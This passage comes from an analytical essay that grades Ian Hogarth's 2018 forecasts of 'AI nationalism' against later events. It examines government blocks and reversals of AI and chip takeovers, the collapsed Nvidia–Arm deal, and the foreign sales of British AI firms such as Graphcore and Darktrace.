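The order also shows that a buyer's success can depend on which government reviews the deal. China stopped SoftBank from buying ABB's Chinese robotics business, whereas the US had let it buy Ampere, an American chip designer. SoftBank completed that purchase on 25 November 2025, according to its *Completion of Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025).

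### The 2018 prediction still hasn't come true

No OECD government is publicly known to have blocked an American or Chinese technology company from buying a machine learning company worth more than $100 million. Benaich and Hogarth's more precise prediction therefore appears not to have come true, even if its 12-month deadline is ignored.

Manus would meet every condition except that China is not a member of the OECD. ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly was large enough, but Musical.ly was a video app. Rain AI sold a minority stake to a Saudi fund and Manchester offered a licence, so neither was a takeover. A confidential case could exist, particularly in the US, but a government could hardly block the sale of a well-known AI company unnoticed.

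### Why counting blocks is misleading

The public count of blocked takeovers is too low because governments can stop deals without announcing it. CFIUS reviews are confidential, and companies that expect to lose usually withdraw before the president has to decide. Chinese rules also let a buyer change or withdraw its plans during a review. Chambers infers that a prohibition usually follows failed talks. If so, successful talks may never become public.

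Merger reviews can also hide political decisions. Qualcomm dropped its $44 billion bid for the Dutch chip company NXP in July 2018, and Intel dropped its $5.4 billion bid for Israel's Tower Semiconductor in 2023, each after failing to get approval from China's competition authority. Many observers blamed tension between China and the US. The authority never had to publish a refusal, so neither deal counts as a block, and any claim about how much competition concerns mattered would be a guess.

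Other deals never start because buyers expect governments to block them. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the Manus ban could deter American technology giants from similar purchases. Morgan Lewis now advises investors to consider licences, joint ventures or less influential stakes in companies with Chinese research roots. Each bid that a buyer drops on such advice supports Hogarth's forecast but won't appear in any list of government orders. Nobody can count these bids, because buyers also stay away over price or competition law.

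A raw count, however, overstates how common AI nationalism is. Only one of the 13 targets in the table had AI as its main product. The Emcore unit sold for less than the price of a large house in some cities, and the Elmos factory made car chips using older technology. Governments may care about such businesses because of military supply or dependence on China rather than AI.

### Grades for blocking and reversal

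Claim 2, that states would block foreign purchases, came true for chips but only barely for AI. The table lists eight formal orders, issued by five countries, against purchases or licences involving AI or chip firms. There were three prominent orders in the eight and a half years before Hogarth's essay (Aixtron, Lattice and Qualcomm), but all three came between December 2016 and March 2018, and the pace since the essay has been no faster than in that period. After the essay, Britain, Italy, Germany and China began issuing orders too. Five of the eight orders came by the end of 2022, within a generous reading of "the next few years", but the only one that protected an AI company came in 2026.

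Claim 4, that governments would undo some completed deals, also came true. Hogarth deserves more credit for this one because his timeline contained no example of a reversal, although one had happened in 2012, when President Obama made a Chinese-owned company sell American wind farms. Britain's Newport order fulfilled the claim for chips in November 2022. The Manus reversal fulfilled it for AI in 2026, late but almost exactly in the form Hogarth had imagined when he asked whether Britain should take DeepMind back from Google.

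## Nvidia's bid for Arm and the fate of Britain's AI firms

Governments have repeatedly stopped Chinese buyers from acquiring chip firms, but they have nearly always allowed buyers from allied countries to do so. The biggest possible exception is the $40 billion bid by Nvidia, an American chip company, for the British chip designer Arm. The bid collapsed in February 2022 during a British national security investigation, but no government had blocked it, and the strongest objections concerned competition.

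### What Arm sells and why rivals feared Nvidia

Arm designs processors but doesn't make them. It licenses its designs to other companies, along with an instruction set architecture, the basic set of commands that a processor can carry out. Software written for one architecture won't normally run on another without extra work, so a company that has built its products on Arm's architecture can't easily switch. Apple, Amazon, Google, Qualcomm and Nvidia all use Arm's technology in their chips.

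The arrangement works because Arm has not competed with its customers. Announcing its lawsuit against the deal, the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition authority, noted that people often call Arm the "Switzerland" of the chip industry (FTC, 2021). Customers also show Arm confidential plans so that its engineers can help them design and test new chips. If Nvidia owned Arm, some customers would be showing those plans to a competitor.

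Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified ways Nvidia could use Arm against its rivals. Nvidia could refuse to license Arm's next design to a company selling competing Arm-based data centre processors, charge that company more for it or supply a worse version. Nvidia could also make its graphics processors, which had over 90% of the data centre market, work best with its own Arm-based chips, so that customers would buy both from Nvidia. The CMA's *NVIDIA* (2021) concluded that the extra sales would probably be worth more to Nvidia than the lost licence fees. The CMA expected harm to competition in chips for data centres, cars, games consoles and internet-connected devices.

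Nvidia offered to keep licensing Arm's designs openly and on equal terms. The CMA rejected the offer because the contracts and markets were too complex, and changing too fast, for anyone to write such a promise clearly and enforce it.

### How the deal fell apart

SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for about £24 billion. The British government let the purchase go ahead but required SoftBank to promise to keep Arm's main research centre in Cambridge and double employment there, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. On 13 September 2020, SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia.

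At first British ministers seemed unlikely to intervene. Williams (2020), in *The sale of Arm is a test case for silicon nationalism*, cites a senior government source who told the BBC that ministers would not block the sale but might attach conditions. One source reportedly said a block would be "four years too late", since SoftBank already owned Arm. Ministers also wanted a trade deal with the US after Brexit, and some feared that blocking the sale would make one harder to get.

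The government changed course seven months later, on 19 April 2021, when Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, issued a public interest intervention notice on national security grounds. This gave ministers the final say on whether the deal was against the public interest. The CMA sent him its competition findings in July. On 16 November his successor, Nadine Dorries, ordered an in-depth investigation of both competition and national security, which was due to last 24 weeks. She could then have acted against the deal on either ground, or found no threat to the public interest and left any competition problems to the CMA.

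Other authorities were also investigating. The European Commission opened an in-depth inquiry on 27 October 2021, on competition grounds alone. According to the Commission's *Mergers* (2021), Nvidia had already offered commitments, but they were too weak to settle the Commission's doubts. On 2 December the FTC sued to block the deal, with all four commissioners in favour. The trial was due to begin in August 2022. Nvidia also needed China's approval, which it never received.

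Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the sale of Arm on 8 February 2022, blaming "significant regulatory challenges" in a joint statement (NVIDIA and SoftBank Group, 2022). SoftBank kept $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance, and Nvidia kept its 20-year licence to use Arm's technology. The CMA cancelled its inquiry the same day, and the FTC dropped its case.

### Did a state block the takeover?

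The best reason to count Arm as a blocked takeover is that ministers twice cited national security, even though the buyer came from Britain's closest ally. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Dorries (2021) wrote that the security of Arm's designs was "uniquely important" to the UK because so many devices rely on them and so many companies license them. Nvidia also had good reason to fear a British veto. PYMNTS's *Collapse of Nvidia-Arm $66B Chip Deal Shows More Than Antitrust Woes* argues that national security mattered as well as competition, because the authorities were unusually tough on chip mergers.

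One weakness of this argument is that no authority had issued a final decision when the Arm deal was abandoned, so it was never blocked. Another is that even the British security case rested partly on competition. City AM's *UK government opens national security probe into Nvidia's $54bn Arm deal* lists the risks in Dorries's letter to the companies, including weaker competition leading to less innovation and variety, rivals giving security a lower priority, and difficulty in building or maintaining defence systems that use Arm's designs. Most of these worries would apply to any owner that competed with Arm's customers, whatever its nationality.

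The lawsuit that an American authority brought to stop the deal is even harder to explain as nationalism. The deal would have given an American company control of Arm's designs, so a US government that wanted national control of AI technology would have welcomed it. King (2022), in *Nvidia to withdraw from acquisition of SoftBank's Arm*, calls the lawsuit the most severe blow to the deal. Nvidia would still have faced it if Britain had dropped its security concerns.

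Arm was also already foreign-owned, so blocking the deal would have left it with its Japanese owner, SoftBank, as the deal's collapse did. SoftBank listed Arm's shares in New York in September 2023 and kept about 90% of the company. Sisco reports in *SoftBank's $6.5 Billion Deal for Chip Firm Ampere Wins FTC Nod* that SoftBank was still the majority owner in November 2025.

The Arm case therefore supports only a weaker version of Hogarth's forecast, that governments would start to question foreign takeovers. Britain settled for promises about jobs and research in 2016, but five years later it was investigating whether a sale between owners from two friendly countries posed risks to national security.

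### Who saw the collapse coming

Hogarth and Benaich (2020) predicted in the *State of AI Report* on 1 October 2020 that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of Arm. The deal had been announced less than three weeks earlier, and the British government reportedly had no plans to stop it. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* counts the prediction among the report's best.

It was a good forecast, but two details reduce its value as evidence for AI nationalism. It appeared in a list of predictions for the next 12 months, and Nvidia expected the deal to take 18, so the prediction was almost certain to come true if read literally. Its wording suggests, though, that Hogarth and Benaich meant the deal would never close. They also didn't say who would stop it, or why. Hogarth told CNBC that he wouldn't be surprised if "somebody" blocked the deal, because governments had become less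 afraid to discuss technological sovereignty, but that he and Benaich were "not making a call on which actor does it" (*Tech investors predict Nvidia's $40 billion Arm acquisition will be blocked*, 2020). A lawsuit by an American competition authority therefore fulfilled the prediction, just as a British security order would have.

Benaich also had a financial interest in the subject. The 2020 survey disclosed that he and his investment firm owned shares in Graphcore, a British company whose AI chips competed with Nvidia's.

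Other forecasters were doubtful too. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will NVIDIA acquire Arm by March 31, 2022?* (2020) collected estimates from 141 people. When the question closed on 17 August 2021, they put the chance that Nvidia would complete the purchase by 31 March 2022 at 21%. Some of the remaining 79% must have reflected the possibility that the deal would be delayed rather than abandoned. These forecasters knew about Britain's intervention, which Hogarth and Benaich did not, but the question closed three days before the British government published the summary of the CMA's findings and months before the FTC sued.

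### What happened to the five British firms

Since 2018, foreign buyers have bought Graphcore and Darktrace, two of the five British firms that Hogarth named, and the government blocked neither sale. The table shows the ownership of Prowler, Ocado and Benevolent as of 2025, which may have changed since.

| Firm | Business | Owner | Sale to a foreign buyer | Government review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
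| Prowler (now Secondmind) | Decision-making software | Private investors | None known | None known |
| Graphcore | AI chips | SoftBank, Japan | July 2024, price undisclosed | Cleared after a security review, no known terms |
| Ocado | Online groceries and warehouse robots | Public shareholders | None known | None known |
| Darktrace | AI for cyber security | Thoma Bravo, US | October 2024, $5.3 billion | Approvals received, no known terms |
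| Benevolent | Drug discovery with AI | Osaka Holdings, Luxembourg | None known, but merged into its current owner in 2025 | None known |

Graphcore is the closest parallel to DeepMind, because it was trying to compete at the leading edge of AI and ran short of money. Investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. A deal with Microsoft then fell through, sales stayed weak, and in 2023 the company warned that it needed new funds to keep going. SoftBank announced in July 2024 that it had bought Graphcore. Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) reports that the price was less than the nearly $700 million that investors had put in, so employees with ordinary shares received nothing. Other press reports put the price at about $600 million or at $500 million, a figure that Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, called inaccurate.

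Toon said the government had approved the sale after a national security review. The Telegraph had reported in February that people close to the talks feared a delay under the NSI Act, but the deal still went through. SoftBank said it would expand the British team and keep the headquarters in Bristol, though the government is not known to have made either a condition of approval.

Darktrace was in a much stronger position. It was profitable and listed on the London Stock Exchange when the American investment firm Thoma Bravo agreed to buy it in April 2024. Its board thought the London market undervalued it. Thoma Bravo completed the purchase on 1 October (Darktrace, 2024).

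The government hasn't said publicly whether it reviewed the Darktrace deal under the NSI Act, but it almost certainly did. AI for cyber security falls within the Act's compulsory notification rules, and Thoma Bravo was buying the whole company. Shortly before completion, Darktrace's *s430(2B) Companies Act 2006* notice stated that the only outstanding approval was a foreign one, so Britain must already have given any clearance the deal needed.

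The other three companies are weaker evidence because nobody bid for them, so the government had no takeover to block. Prowler renamed itself Secondmind and moved into software for designing cars. Tencent, one of the three bidders Hogarth had imagined, led a $24 million investment in the company in 2019 but did not buy it. Ocado's shares jumped in June 2023 on press speculation about an American bid, possibly from Amazon, but no offer followed.

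Benevolent listed in Amsterdam in 2022 by merging with a Luxembourg shell company, and its shares then lost most of their value. In 2025 it delisted and merged into Osaka Holdings, a private Luxembourg company. The 2025 merger appears to have been a reorganisation among existing shareholders rather than a sale to a foreign technology firm.

Britain was not unusual in letting a buyer from a friendly country take over a leading AI company. In July 2024, one day before SoftBank announced the Graphcore deal, the American chip company AMD agreed to buy Finland's Silo AI for about $665 million. Silo AI, a Helsinki company that builds AI models and software for businesses, described itself as the largest private AI laboratory in Europe. Finland has its own law for screening foreign buyers, but its government is not known to have objected, and AMD completed the purchase in August.

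### Why friendly buyers usually succeed

Critics of these sales argue that even a friendly owner can weaken a country. Hermann Hauser, one of Arm's founders, wrote an open letter to the prime minister in September 2020, objecting mainly that American ownership would bring Arm under American trade restrictions. He argued that the American government could then decide where hundreds of British electronics companies that rely on Arm could sell their products, and that Britain would have given up its "most powerful trade weapon". Hauser also feared job losses, which he said had been heavy after Nvidia bought the Bristol chip company Icera in 2011.

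Hauser's point about trade restrictions is a good one, because a buyer that keeps every promise about jobs and headquarters must still obey its own government's laws. His point is also closer to Hogarth's reasoning than the risks British ministers cited, since it concerns which state controls the technology.

In an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, Davies points to the loss of research capacity. Britain's standing in AI research depends heavily on DeepMind, which Google owns. Without DeepMind, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2% to 1.9%. Davies thinks the pursuit of national champions has distracted governments from deciding what an AI industry should do for the British economy, and he doesn't conclude that Britain should simply have blocked more sales.

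The main reply to the critics is that young AI companies need large amounts of capital, which blocking a sale doesn't provide. DeepMind gave access to computing power as one reason for selling to Google. Toon said Graphcore had raised a "tiny" amount compared with its main competitors, and that its 500 employees competed with companies that had tens of thousands. If ministers had blocked the sale to SoftBank, Graphcore would still have needed a buyer or a rescue. According to *Europe's AI chip moment* (Harold, 2026), Graphcore was receiving renewed investment under SoftBank by November 2026.

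A lack of capital doesn't explain every sale. Former Graphcore employees also blamed poor commercial and technical decisions, which more money might not have fixed. Darktrace was profitable and did not need a rescue. Arm was an established company whose owner wanted to sell. In cases like these, blocking the sale would mainly have cost shareholders money, and a government could reasonably decide that national control was worth that loss.

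Hauser's own proposal was for the government to invest £1–2 billion in a London listing of Arm and take a "golden share", a stake that would let it veto a later takeover. The government didn't do this, but it has since become more willing to invest in AI companies. In June 2026 it announced a £1.1 billion package for AI hardware (Koopman, 2026, *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*). Its Sovereign AI fund then backed Callosum, a Cambridge start-up whose software spreads AI work across different kinds of chips, and joined a $720 million funding round for the chip company Fractile in November.

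These investments fit Hogarth's broader expectation that states would support national champions. The takeover forecast was harder to get right because a government that wants to keep its AI companies can help fund them without offending an ally. But most of Fractile's named backers were international investors, so public money has not removed the need for foreign capital.

### Grade for friendly buyers

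Claim 3, that states would also stop buyers from allied countries, has not come true. No government is publicly known to have formally blocked an allied buyer of an AI or chip firm since June 2018. China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus stopped an American buyer, but China and the US are rivals.

The closest case under investment screening is probably the Taiwanese company GlobalWafers' €4.35 billion bid for Siltronic, a German maker of silicon wafers for chips. The offer expired on 31 January 2022, before the German government had finished its security review. The government blamed the late arrival of China's merger approval. GlobalWafers was a friendly buyer only in a loose sense, since Taiwan has no formal alliance with Germany. Even if the Siltronic and Arm cases both counted as obstruction, neither government formally blocked the deal.

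Governments have blocked buyers from allied countries in other industries. France stopped the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, a maker of night-vision components, in 2020. President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025, although President Trump allowed the deal on conditions that June. Hogarth was therefore right that an alliance would not always protect a buyer, but wrong to expect that AI would be the industry where governments blocked allied takeovers.

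Hogarth was more accurate about Britain. He doubted in his essay that the government would stop a foreign company from buying one of the five firms, and it allowed foreign takeovers of both Graphcore and Darktrace. But this judgement was separate from his general forecast and more pessimistic, so claim 3 is still a miss.
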